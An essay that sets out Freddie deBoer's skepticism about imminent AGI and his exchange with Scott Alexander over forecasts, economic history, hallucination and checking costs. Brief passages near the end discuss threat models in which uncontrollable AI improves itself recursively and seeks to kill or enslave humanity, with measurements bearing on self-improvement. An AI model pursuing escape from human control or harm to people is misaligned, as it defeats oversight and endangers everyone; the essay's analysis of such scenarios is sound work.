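# Freddie deBoer's skepticism about imminent AGI and AI-driven transformation

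## What deBoer and his opponents each claim

Freddie deBoer is an American essayist with a doctorate in English. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) introduces him as a former academic who now publishes a Substack newsletter. In essays between 2024 and 2026, he has argued that artificial intelligence is not about to transform human life, and that many who forecast such a transformation are selling it or longing for it. He claims no technical expertise, and presents one list of his opinions on technology as things he thinks "without any particular qualifications". He draws more on economic history and human psychology than on computer science, though he makes some firm claims about how the software works.

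DeBoer's targets are the people he calls AI maximalists, meaning anyone who expects AI to remake human life soon, for good or ill. The label covers both Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is among those who have answered deBoer directly. Alexander has put numbers and dates on his predictions, so his version of the opposing view is easier to test than most.

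Both sides use three terms. A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, however it works internally. A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) makes the usual comparison, to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI could in principle exist for years before it transformed anything, and much of the disagreement is about that interval.

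### The essays

The exchange with Alexander began in 2024, when deBoer published *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. The essay starts from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warnings of an AI revolution and proposes the rule that we should presume we do not live in an especially important period of human history. Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released on October 1. deBoer's response, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, restates the rule and adds an argument that technical progress has slowed since about 1970.

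DeBoer published *The Rage of the AI Guy* in 2025 in response to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who had accused skeptics of denial. Its longest footnote describes in detail how language models might disappoint. In February 2026, deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years, in a post that Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes at length. He deliberately chose economic measures; in a passage that Arnold Kling reproduces in *AI and the Economy*, he complains that terms such as AGI and "the Singularity" (the supposed point at which technology outruns human control or comprehension) have no scientific definition and let people move the goalposts.

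*We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, also from 2026, responds to the writer Katherine Dee, who had argued that the Singularity has already happened and cited the iPhone and 3D scans of her unborn children as evidence. deBoer replies that a revolution most people failed to notice cannot have been very significant.

### What deBoer denies

DeBoer's broadest denial, in the first 2024 essay, is that people looking back in 25, 50 or 500 years will almost certainly not see the 2020s, or the first half of this century, as a key turning point. He bases this presumption on how small a slice of human existence any one lifetime covers, and he allows that extraordinary evidence could overturn it. He treats a few other limits as absolute. He says AI will not bring free energy or eternal life, and that nobody will upload a mind to a computer, because he thinks a mind cannot exist apart from its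 brain.

DeBoer is less definite about AGI than his tone suggests. He calls the story in the 2025 footnote, which contains no AGI, "perfectly plausible" but admits that it is chancy. He does assert without hedging that language models do not reason, and that the hope of a leap from them to general intelligence therefore rests on mysticism about how they work.

DeBoer doubts that AI will replace jobs on a mass scale because models sometimes present false statements as fact, which the industry calls hallucination. As long as they do, he argues, somebody has to check their output. In his scenario, companies hope to need human checkers only temporarily but find that they always need them. The model remains an assistant, the productivity gain stays limited, and lawsuits over conspicuous mistakes keep cautious firms from removing the human.

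### What he grants

deBoer is not saying that AI is useless, and his concessions have shifted over time. In 2025 he imagined a future in which coding assistants could edit and tidy programs but not write them whole. By 2026 deBoer was writing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "has genuinely transformed how programmers write software". He calls this great, and largely beside the point, since code cannot insulate a house or lay a water pipe.

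On medicine he has moved the other way, toward more skepticism. After hearing an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, a researcher at Google DeepMind, deBoer wrote in the second 2024 essay that drug discovery was "definitely a big deal" and one of the very few places where the hype might be warranted. He objected mostly to the word "intelligence," because he saw no reason to call a working algorithm a mind. In the 2026 essay, he lowered his estimate to "real if modest contributions" to protein folding and the screening of drug candidates.

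He says less about lost jobs. He expects some, since the 2025 scenario has companies replacing people with bots that do the work worse. His proposed bet would count the economy as "normal" even with unemployment at 18%. That figure is a margin of safety for someone with $5,000 at stake, not his forecast. Still, it shows that he is betting against an upheaval, and that a bad few years for office workers would not by themselves prove him wrong.

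DeBoer's broadest concession is that machines that approximate parts of human thinking will bring "significant changes to human life", gradually and piecemeal. He considers climate change, gene editing and debt crises at least as significant.

All this is consistent with the denials, because he sets such a high bar for a new epoch. He compares AI with electricity, indoor plumbing, refrigeration and antibiotics, and asks which modern invention anyone would trade them for. A technology can matter enormously to some people and still fall short of that bar. His example is cystic fibrosis. A child with the disease can now expect to live far longer than a child could a year or two earlier, yet recent gains in life expectancy across the whole population look small compared with those of the era that produced germ theory and the first antibiotics. AI could likewise change programmers' daily work,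 or find a drug that saves particular patients, while most people still heat their homes and get to work much as they did before.

One weakness in deBoer's position is that he never says how much gradual change would add up to a remade life. He also expects human genome editing to "fundamentally transform many elements of human life" within a hundred years, which is hard to square with his refrain that this is the world we get. So he cannot be ruling out transformation by technology in general. His claim must be that, on present evidence, AI will not bring it about, and certainly not soon.

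### Alexander's forecast

Alexander (2026) gathered his views in a June post, *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long several further steps would take. He assumes throughout that there is no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research.

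| Alexander's estimates, June 2026 | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap: from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| From AGI to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
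| From AGI to AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Alexander's definition of AGI is less demanding than deBoer's use of the term. deBoer says language models lack understanding of causality, long-term planning and control of physical systems, among other things. He also brings up sentience, and accuses Altman and others of weakening the definition to protect share prices. Software that did nine-tenths of office work but had no body or inner life would be AGI for Alexander and probably not for deBoer.

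Alexander defends these dates by pointing out that models can already answer questions in quantum physics, which take more raw intelligence than most office jobs. He concludes that raw intelligence no longer holds them back. They still get confused, show little initiative, lack awareness of their situation and hallucinate, but he thinks those faults are shrinking at a rate one can roughly measure. His main evidence is METR's graph of "time horizons", which tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that length doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months afterwards, which means yearly growth rose from about threefold to eightfold. Alexander expects the curve to reach human level near the early end of his range. The figures come from programming,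 machine learning and cybersecurity, though, so applying them to other knowledge work takes a further judgment. He supports that judgment partly with his own impression that qualities that are hard to measure are improving about as fast.

AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Alexander calls this one of his biggest uncertainties. Progress depends on some mix of talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when AI makes research talent far more plentiful than the computing power needed for experiments. The process might stall for lack of computers, or it might accelerate with no obvious limit.

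It could come later for several reasons:

- Progress may be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less material to train on.
- Models may need to learn continuously on the job, and the notes they now keep for themselves may be a poor substitute for memory.
- The world may run short of computing power around 2028, and that could hurt more than he expects.

For dates past 2045, he cites the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and says he defers somewhat to intelligent people who regard AI as a normal technology.

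The diffusion gap is his answer to economists who say new technology spreads slowly, and he largely agrees with them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies that sell it, so he halves the figure to get a median of 10 years. The gap could be shorter because AGI could manage its own adoption. A firm that buys computers has to hire technicians and security staff, but an AGI could do that work itself and train the employees too. Regulation accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to a gap of more than 10 years. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

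His median estimates are that superhuman AI will arrive four years after AGI and that AGI will take ten years to spread through the economy, so he thinks machines will probably outdo the best human minds before that spread is complete. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and economic output goes "vertical" around the end of that decade. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population, and a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it. Either outcome would be the break in history that deBoer says we should presume against.

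### Where they part

The two men disagree about what history implies, what the models can do, and how soon the economy will show it.

deBoer thinks the long record of failed predictions and decades of slow change is the best guide to the next few decades. Alexander gives this history some weight, which is part of why he puts a quarter of his probability after 2045, but he gives more to the recent trend in AI. They also disagree about hallucination and lack of initiative, which Alexander considers faults that are disappearing, while deBoer thinks they follow from what a language model is and will persist however much the models grow.

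DeBoer and Alexander disagree less about the economy over the next few years than their quarrel suggests. If Alexander's two estimates are independent, they imply only about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AGI arrives by 2027 and then takes over half of knowledge work within three years. The estimates are probably not independent, since AI that speeds up its own research would likely speed up its own adoption too, so his real figure may be higher. Even so, the fairly ordinary economy that deBoer offered to bet on for February 2029 is consistent with the scenario Alexander considers most likely, in which AGI is still two years away at that point. DeBoer's expectations and that scenario become incompatible only in the late 2030s.

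## Whether history makes a transformation unlikely

### The odds of living in a special time

DeBoer's Temporal Copernican Principle is named after the Copernican principle in cosmology, which holds that people on Earth have no privileged place in the universe. He argues for the same modesty about time. He estimates that humans have existed for about 250,000 years, assumes they will last another 50,000, and calculates that a long life of 100 years covers 0.33% of the combined 300,000 years. He asks why anyone should expect so small a share to contain an especially important period. As Alexander pointed out, the correct figure is 0.033%, a tenth of deBoer's, which makes his argument stronger.

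The bigger problem is that the calculation treats important events as equally likely in every century. Alexander replies that new weapons and environmental disasters were obviously more likely in the 20th century than in some century around 184,000 BC. As a check, he points out that deBoer was alive in 1983, when humanity probably came closest to destroying itself and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. By deBoer's arithmetic, it was very unlikely that he would be alive for that event.

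Alexander distinguishes kinds of events by what they are spread evenly over, an idea he borrows loosely from the philosopher Toby Ord. Asteroid strikes are spread over calendar time, so deBoer's method works for them. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of all people who have ever lived are alive now, a figure deBoer also gives. Inventions and their consequences are spread over technical progress, so a century with ten times the progress should have ten times as many.

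Progress is harder to measure than years or people. World output has risen from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, so two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms happened in that period. But on that measure, a tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 counts for more than the invention of farming, if farming raised it from 10 to 100. Alexander therefore uses logarithms, which give equal weight to equal percentage gains, and the share falls to about 20%. DeBoer objects that progress has slowed, so Alexander then switches to total factor productivity, the output growth that added labor and capital do not explain. From a rough reading of a published graph, he estimates that 15% of all logarithmic growth in total factor productivity happened in deBoer's lifetime.

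Alexander borrows the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the Singularity as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If such changes keep pace with logarithmic progress, and one lifetime contains 15% of the progress so far, the two changes to date imply an expected 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 per lifetime. Alexander treats this as a 30% chance. If the changes arrive independently, the chance of at least one is about 26% (1 − e^−0.3), but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. As a sanity check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

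So the same history yields 0.033% or 30%, depending on the reference class, the set of cases used to estimate the starting probability. Alexander's class suits technology much better than deBoer's, though it contains only two events. A skeptic could also choose another. In his 2025 essay, deBoer lists people who expected a new age that never came, from the Jacobins to the followers of a Xhosa girl whose prophecy led to a famine. If AI forecasts belong in that class, their chance of coming true looks close to zero. But the list includes only failures, and using it this way groups prophecies with forecasts based on measurements.

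Both men accept that evidence can outweigh the starting probability. Alexander says that a newborn has only a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles, but one who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should abandon that number at once. DeBoer allows for extraordinary evidence. The starting probability determines how strong that evidence must be. To raise a probability of 0.033% to 50%, the evidence must be about 3,000 times as likely in a world on the brink of transformation as in an ordinary one. Starting from 30%, it only has to be a little over twice as likely.

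In his rejoinder, deBoer said that on Alexander's scheme people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times extraordinary, yet Alexander clearly thinks the present matters more. He is right that the scheme doesn't single out the present. It gives a probability for a whole lifetime, so Alexander's much nearer dates for AGI have to come from evidence about AI. But the examples are a problem for deBoer, because he believes that life changed more in the century after 1870 than ever before. If so, someone who followed his rule in the 1860s would have wrongly presumed that no transformation was coming.

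### Growth since 1970

DeBoer's better historical argument is that progress has already slowed. If it has, he reasons, it may slow further, and charts that show progress rising forever are a poor guide. He takes his evidence from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon argues that a group of inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, transformed American life between 1870 and 1970, and that progress since then has been slower and narrower.

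Gordon (2016) reports in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that American output per hour grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate, compared with 43 years at the 1970–2014 rate. Education and added capital contributed about the same in all three periods, so the difference comes from total factor productivity, which grew almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as in the other periods. Computers and the internet raised growth in output per hour to 2.26% a year from 1994 to 2004, but Gordon thought this was unlikely to happen again and forecast 1.20% a year for 2015 to 2040.

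To show what this meant for ordinary people, deBoer imagines two time travelers. The first goes from 1910 to 1960. In 1910, this traveler's home very likely has an outhouse and almost certainly has no electricity, and one household in ten in the country has a telephone. In 1960, nearly every home has plumbing and power, 90% have a telephone and more than 80% have a car. The second traveler goes from 1960 to 2010 and finds better versions of the same things. The telephones are portable and the cars are much safer, but the houses, roads and kitchens are recognizable.

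Infant mortality is the example deBoer returns to most, but his figures for the early twentieth century differ. In 2024 he gave a rate of about 15% for the 1910s, and in 2026 he gave 10% for 1900. *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, supports the lower figure, with about 100 deaths per 1,000 births at the start of the century. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB 2002) also reports that about one baby in ten died around the First World War, and nearly one in five among minorities. But an introduction to the federal *Report on Condition of Women and Child Wage-Earners in the United States*, published from 1910 to 1912, gives one in six for the states that registered births and deaths. Incomplete records help explain the differences. According to *Historical Statistics of the United States*, registration missed about 9% of births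 even in 1935, and the death records of 1900 were also incomplete, so all the early rates are estimates.

By 1960 the records are much firmer. CDC's *Infant mortality rates, by race* gives 26.0 deaths per 1,000, which matches deBoer's 2.6%. (Gordon's summary has the rate below 1% "after 1950", which is too early by decades.) With deBoer's figure of 6 for 2010, the two journeys compare like this:

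| Journey | Deaths per 1,000 births, start to end | Fewer deaths per 1,000 | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 to 1960, starting from deBoer's 15% | 150 to 26 | 124 | 83% |
| 1910 to 1960, starting from about 10% | 100 to 26 | 74 | 74% |
| 1960 to 2010 | 26 to 6 | 20 | 77% |

The fall in infant mortality saved roughly four to six times as many lives in the earlier half-century as in the later one, whichever starting figure is right, but the proportional fall was about the same in both. The decline also did not slow around 1970. *Infant Mortality Rate for the United States*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows a fall of 12% between 1970 and 1973, slightly more than in the whole of the 1950s. Lives are the right measure for deBoer's claim about how much human experience changed, but the figures show that medicine had fewer deaths left to prevent, not that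 it had lost its power to improve.

DeBoer replies that if there was not much further to go, that proves his point. He follows Gordon in calling the great improvements one-time gains, since a country goes from outhouses to plumbing only once. That is a good reason not to expect the same gains again, but it gives no reason to rule out others. DeBoer himself names things people still badly need, including cheaper energy, more housing and better cancer treatments.

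The comparison of travelers also depends on what one chooses to look at. In *No, I Mean It*, deBoer dares readers to go a month without language models, then a month without indoor plumbing, and say which was harder. One reader, who had lived without plumbing in a Chinese village, disagreed about which mattered more. The reader wrote that life without plumbing would have been unpleasant but would have left them the same person, while without the knowledge that came with the information age they would have been someone else. Most people would probably still choose plumbing. But the dare measures how much people would miss a technology within a month, and a technology can change a society greatly without anyone missing it that soon.

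Gordon's numbers are evidence against the idea that progress always accelerates, as deBoer says. They are less useful for predicting what a new technology will do. Alexander's 15% already allows for the slowdown, because he took it from productivity data. The growth rate has also changed before, nearly doubling after 1920. Gordon made his forecast years before ChatGPT and assumed that innovation would continue at its recent rate, which is what the two sides dispute.

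### Bits and atoms

DeBoer explains the slowdown by saying that "bits are easy, atoms are hard". He argues that software works on screens and in files, whereas the gains that mattered most came from steel, concrete, copper wire, chlorine and penicillin. Gordon makes a more careful version of this argument. He finds that advances since 1970 have gone mainly into entertainment, communication and information, while progress slowed in food, clothing, shelter, transportation, health and working conditions. He also cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observes that many service jobs consist of cooking, serving and cleaning, and that a worker brought from the 14th century could do many of them after a little training.

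This is mostly right as a description of the past 50 years, but it is less of a barrier than deBoer makes it sound, because knowledge has always reached the physical world through the people who act on it. Germ theory, which is on his own list of great advances, is an idea that saved lives once doctors and engineers applied it to hands, instruments and drinking water. Software that found a better drug would work the same way. People would still have to test and make the drug, which would delay its benefits but not prevent them.

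He also says that language models have added to things that were already plentiful in 2022, such as text, images, songs and apps. Recorded music is a good test, because the streaming service Deezer counts both what people upload and what they play. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive every day, making up more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the plays to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, real plays of AI-generated tracks make up less than half of one percent of all streams.

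This is close to what deBoer would predict, but the low share partly reflects Deezer's own policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Listeners do not seem to be avoiding the music because they can hear the difference. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, 97% of people could not tell which was which. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) also reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data show that 57% of people have some. A service that promoted these tracks might well see a higher share, but they would mostly be replacing songs that people already had plenty of.

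Breast cancer screening offers evidence on the other side. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and Lund University says these specialists are in short supply. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the same trial.

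Here AI relieved a real scarcity and the benefit was physical, which counts against the broader claim that digital technology cannot change anything beyond the screen. The result does not refute deBoer, who accepts that AI makes modest contributions to medicine and mainly criticizes language models, a different kind of software. The gain is also modest. The panel's figures work out to 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, the trial's main measure, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference small enough to be chance.

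### Slow starts

DeBoer's favorite precedent for AI is the Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence all human DNA. He recalls that when he was in high school, writers assumed in dozens of articles that sequencing would transform medicine, and advisers told medical students to prepare for drugs tailored to each patient's genes. This did not happen, or at least not as promised. He concludes that experts can all agree that a revolution is coming and be wrong.

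People who expect more of AI prefer to compare it to electricity. Power stations were selling electricity by the 1880s, yet by Gordon's figures output per hour grew more slowly between 1890 and 1920 than it has since 1970. Growth surged after 1920. The best-known explanation, given by the economic historian Paul David in 1990, is that factories gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained far more from rearranging buildings and work around many small motors, which took decades.

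deBoer uses electricity for the opposite purpose. Anyone who stood on a hill above a town at night, before and after it got power, could see the difference, and he asks AI's promoters to show him something comparable. It is a reasonable request. But he also holds it against AI that a few years of language models have left economic growth at about 2%, and electricity would have failed that test for a generation. A skeptic in 1910 who pointed to the productivity figures would have been right about the figures and badly wrong about the next 60 years.

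But promoters of any disappointing technology can say the same. In a comment on deBoer's essay, a scientist says that sequencing is steadily transforming medicine, but slowly, because biology is complicated and expensive to study. So it isn't clear that the Genome Project should count as a failure. We would expect a slow start whether or not a technology eventually proved transformative, so a slow start is weak evidence either way. For the same reason, "wait longer" can't be the whole defense of a forecast, so it matters that Alexander attached dates to his.

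Nuclear power is a better precedent for deBoer's case, though he gives it less emphasis. The technology worked, and in the 1950s it would have been rational to expect it to supply most of the world's energy. It never did, which deBoer attributes to people and their demands, not to physics. AI could likewise change less than expected even if the models do everything their makers hope, and Alexander agrees that regulation could hold it back for a long time.

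### Why people believe it

DeBoer thinks the evidence for a transformation is thin, and he gives two other reasons why so many intelligent people expect one. The first is a deep dissatisfaction with the commutes, loan payments and pointless meetings of modern life, and also with aging and death. He thinks people who have given up on gradual improvement long for a break that will end all of it. The second is that everyone experiences the world from their own point of view and so tends to feel that their own time must be special. He says that he is not judging anyone's character, and that he has to resist this feeling himself.

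Some of this is plausible. If people tend to overrate their own era, a widespread feeling that a turning point is coming is weak evidence that one is. The explanation is harder to apply to people who expect AI to kill everyone, since they don't seem to be hoping for relief. deBoer says that they and the optimists act on the same emotional impulses. He may be right, but a theory that explains hope and dread equally well is hard to test.

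Some readers also turned deBoer's argument about motives against him. One, commenting on his first essay, wondered whether he had his own urge to see the present as an ordinary period of history. Another, under his reply to Alexander, suggested that expecting a future much like the present comforts people who will not live to see anything better. These guesses are about as good as his, and none of them bears on whether the forecast is true, since a person who longs for a cure can still read a drug trial correctly. To show that the forecasters are wrong, deBoer has to show that the machines cannot do what the forecasters expect.

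## Whether language models can do what is promised

DeBoer makes two technical claims and tends to treat them as one. The first is that language models imitate text and do not reason. The second is that they will keep making errors that nobody can predict, so people will have to check everything and the gains will stay small. He holds that no achievement can refute the first claim. His forecast depends on the second, which can be tested.

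### Mimicry and reasoning

The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors coined the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to their meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, which fits how a language model writes. It computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats.

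deBoer takes this as a description of the machinery, so for him it stays true whatever the machine produces. There is, he writes, "no mental space in which reasoning could occur". He pairs the parrot with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching symbols to other symbols. His written replies convince Chinese speakers outside that he is fluent, yet he understands none of them.

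In 2024 deBoer took a related point from the linguist Noam Chomsky. On this view, the brain supplies the rules of human language, whereas a language model starts with no fixed rules and has to estimate everything from data, so its grasp of language will always be approximate. As evidence, deBoer noted that AI had failed to produce a complete working grammar of a human language. This is weak evidence, because linguists have not produced such a grammar either, and people speak their own language well without being able to write down its grammar.

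The Argument, an online magazine, calls the parrot image misleading because it implies that AI can only repeat its inputs. DeBoer's version is less crude but has a similar gap. "It predicts the next word" describes the system's output but not the calculation that produces it, and often the best way to predict the next line of a long sum is to do the sum.

DeBoer doesn't keep to his own rule, either. To show that ChatGPT cannot reason, he points out that it lost badly at chess to a 1978 game console. If he counts that loss as evidence against reasoning, he must also count solved problems as evidence for it. He also remarks, half joking, that the models usually deny that they can reason. By his own theory, that denial is imitated text and so isn't evidence either way.

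Whether the models reason in some deeper sense is still an open question (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). But the answer matters less to deBoer's forecast than he suggests. In Searle's story, the man in the room gives perfect answers. If Searle's argument is sound, it limits what we should say about the man's mind, but not how useful his replies are. To conclude that the models will disappoint because they do not reason, deBoer also needs the premise that a system without reasoning in his sense cannot do the work people use reasoning for.

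### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a hard test of that premise, because one false step invalidates a proof. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) reproduces the note in which Knuth called this a dramatic advance and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Quanta Magazine reported that in May a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

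Both problems were open, so the models could not have copied solutions from existing text. They may have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. DeBoer's 2025 scenario describes models that "cannot reason robustly", which is now false in mathematics if reasoning is judged by its results.

A narrower doubt remains about whether language models can open new areas of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that his company's model was not building new branches of the field. Proving someone else's conjecture is a different skill from deciding what is worth conjecturing. But most office jobs require neither skill, so this limit does little to support deBoer's skepticism about AI transforming the economy.

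### Errors that give no warning

deBoer's argument from hallucination has held up better. He asked ChatGPT about an old television competition after misremembering two of the contestants, and it confidently went along with his mistake. A quick web search turned up a list of competitors with neither name on it. Teachers he knows catch students using ChatGPT because it invents the sources they cite. He argues that how often it invents things matters less than that it does so at all, because the risk of a sudden falsehood in a medical decision or a large stock trade is too great.

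Language models still make things up. Martin Fowler, who writes about software engineering, finds them useful and sees no choice but to adopt them. But in *I don't like LLMs* (Fowler, 2026), he complains that their fabrications sound as confident as their correct answers.

But "at all" is too strict a standard. No doctor or trader meets it, and institutions that do critical work plan for errors. Mammograms get a second reading because a single radiologist misses some cancers, and the Swedish trial found more of them by adding software that also makes mistakes. The standard should be how often errors occur, how much harm they do and whether anyone catches them in time.

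DeBoer's claim that the errors are unpredictable is better supported. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A single successful test therefore shows less about a model's reliability than it seems to. Users also can't identify errors by tone, because wrong answers sound as confident as right ones.

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

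### What checking costs

With a reliable checker, however, repeated attempts make a correct result more likely. Suppose a model has only a 5% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, but a computer rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them will produce at least one correct proof 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). A random process can thus give dependable results, and deBoer is wrong to treat chance in the architecture as a permanent bar to reliability. The Riemann proof is a full-scale example. Nobody had to read its 17 million lines, though people still had to confirm that the theorem stated at the top was the one Riemann had in mind.

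deBoer says that if people must constantly check a model's output, its value is "vastly diminished". How much it diminishes depends on the ratio between checking a piece of work and doing it. Take a job that needs ten hours by hand. If instructing the model and checking its work takes one hour, a person gets through ten times as much. If it takes eight hours, the gain is 25%, and deBoer's description is about right.

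Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays Christian Catalini's version of this idea, that AI has made it far easier to generate things but not to verify them. Catalini thinks this explains why chat, images and code came first, since a user can look at a picture or run a test on a program. He expects automation to separate work that people can measure from work they cannot. No tool can check a legal strategy or a plan for reorganizing a hospital the way Lean checks a proof, and the person who signs off on it may need nearly as much judgment as the person who wrote it.

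The bottleneck deBoer described, a shortage of human attention, has appeared even in programming, one of the fields where work is easiest to check. *The LLM Critics Are Right. I Use LLMs Anyway* (Theocharis, 2026) recounts what the programmer Armin Ronacher told a Berlin conference in July 2026 about Pi, his team's open-source tool for coding with language models. The team receives so many AI-written contributions to Pi that it does not have time to read them, and it automatically closes almost all of them.

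### Runaway self-improvement

The most extreme forecasts require AI not only to do office work reliably but also to improve itself recursively until it far exceeds human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer argues that the story in which AI kills or enslaves everyone depends on a sudden development that makes self-improvement possible, leads to superintelligence, gives the system intentions of its own, and makes it want to destroy humanity. He calls every part speculative. He also argues that runaway AI is not a scientific concept, because nobody has said what observation would show that it was happening or had failed to happen, so no prediction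 about it can turn out false.

The list is useful, but it proves less than he thinks. Good's argument requires only self-improvement and superintelligence. The usual argument for danger also doesn't assume that a system would want to destroy people, since a powerful system could do enormous harm in pursuit of some other goal. In 2024 deBoer had added consciousness to the properties that doomers must expect to "emerge" from language models, or appear unplanned as the models grow. But he observed himself that the DeepMind tools he praised in the same essay didn't need consciousness, and a dangerous system might not need it either.

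His complaint about definitions is fair to much popular writing, but "runaway" AI progress can be defined more precisely. Suppose AI capability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^r. If r is less than 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, until something like a shortage of chips stops the acceleration. That third case is a reasonable meaning for "runaway", and researchers could test for it if they agreed on a measure of capability.

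According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Good's hypothesis had gone sixty years without empirical validation. In 2026, researchers published two measurements that bear on it.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) uses records that OpenAI released. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. METR calculated that loss on OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, when standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. AI that sped up its own development would produce a curve like this, but so would a better training method that people had found or a large jump in spending on computers. One acceleration also doesn't show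 that the pace will keep rising, and better prediction of code is not the same as greater general intelligence.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closer to the feedback loop by measuring judgment about experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is very fast, but a constant doubling time means exponential growth, where r equals 1. The study also tests models on set tasks, so it does not show that their good choices have made the next model arrive sooner.

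So neither result shows a runaway process. But they do make deBoer's claim that the idea rests on extrapolation and hypothetical cases instead of observation look out of date. Skill at AI research is one ingredient of the loop, and by this measure the models have passed the human experts.

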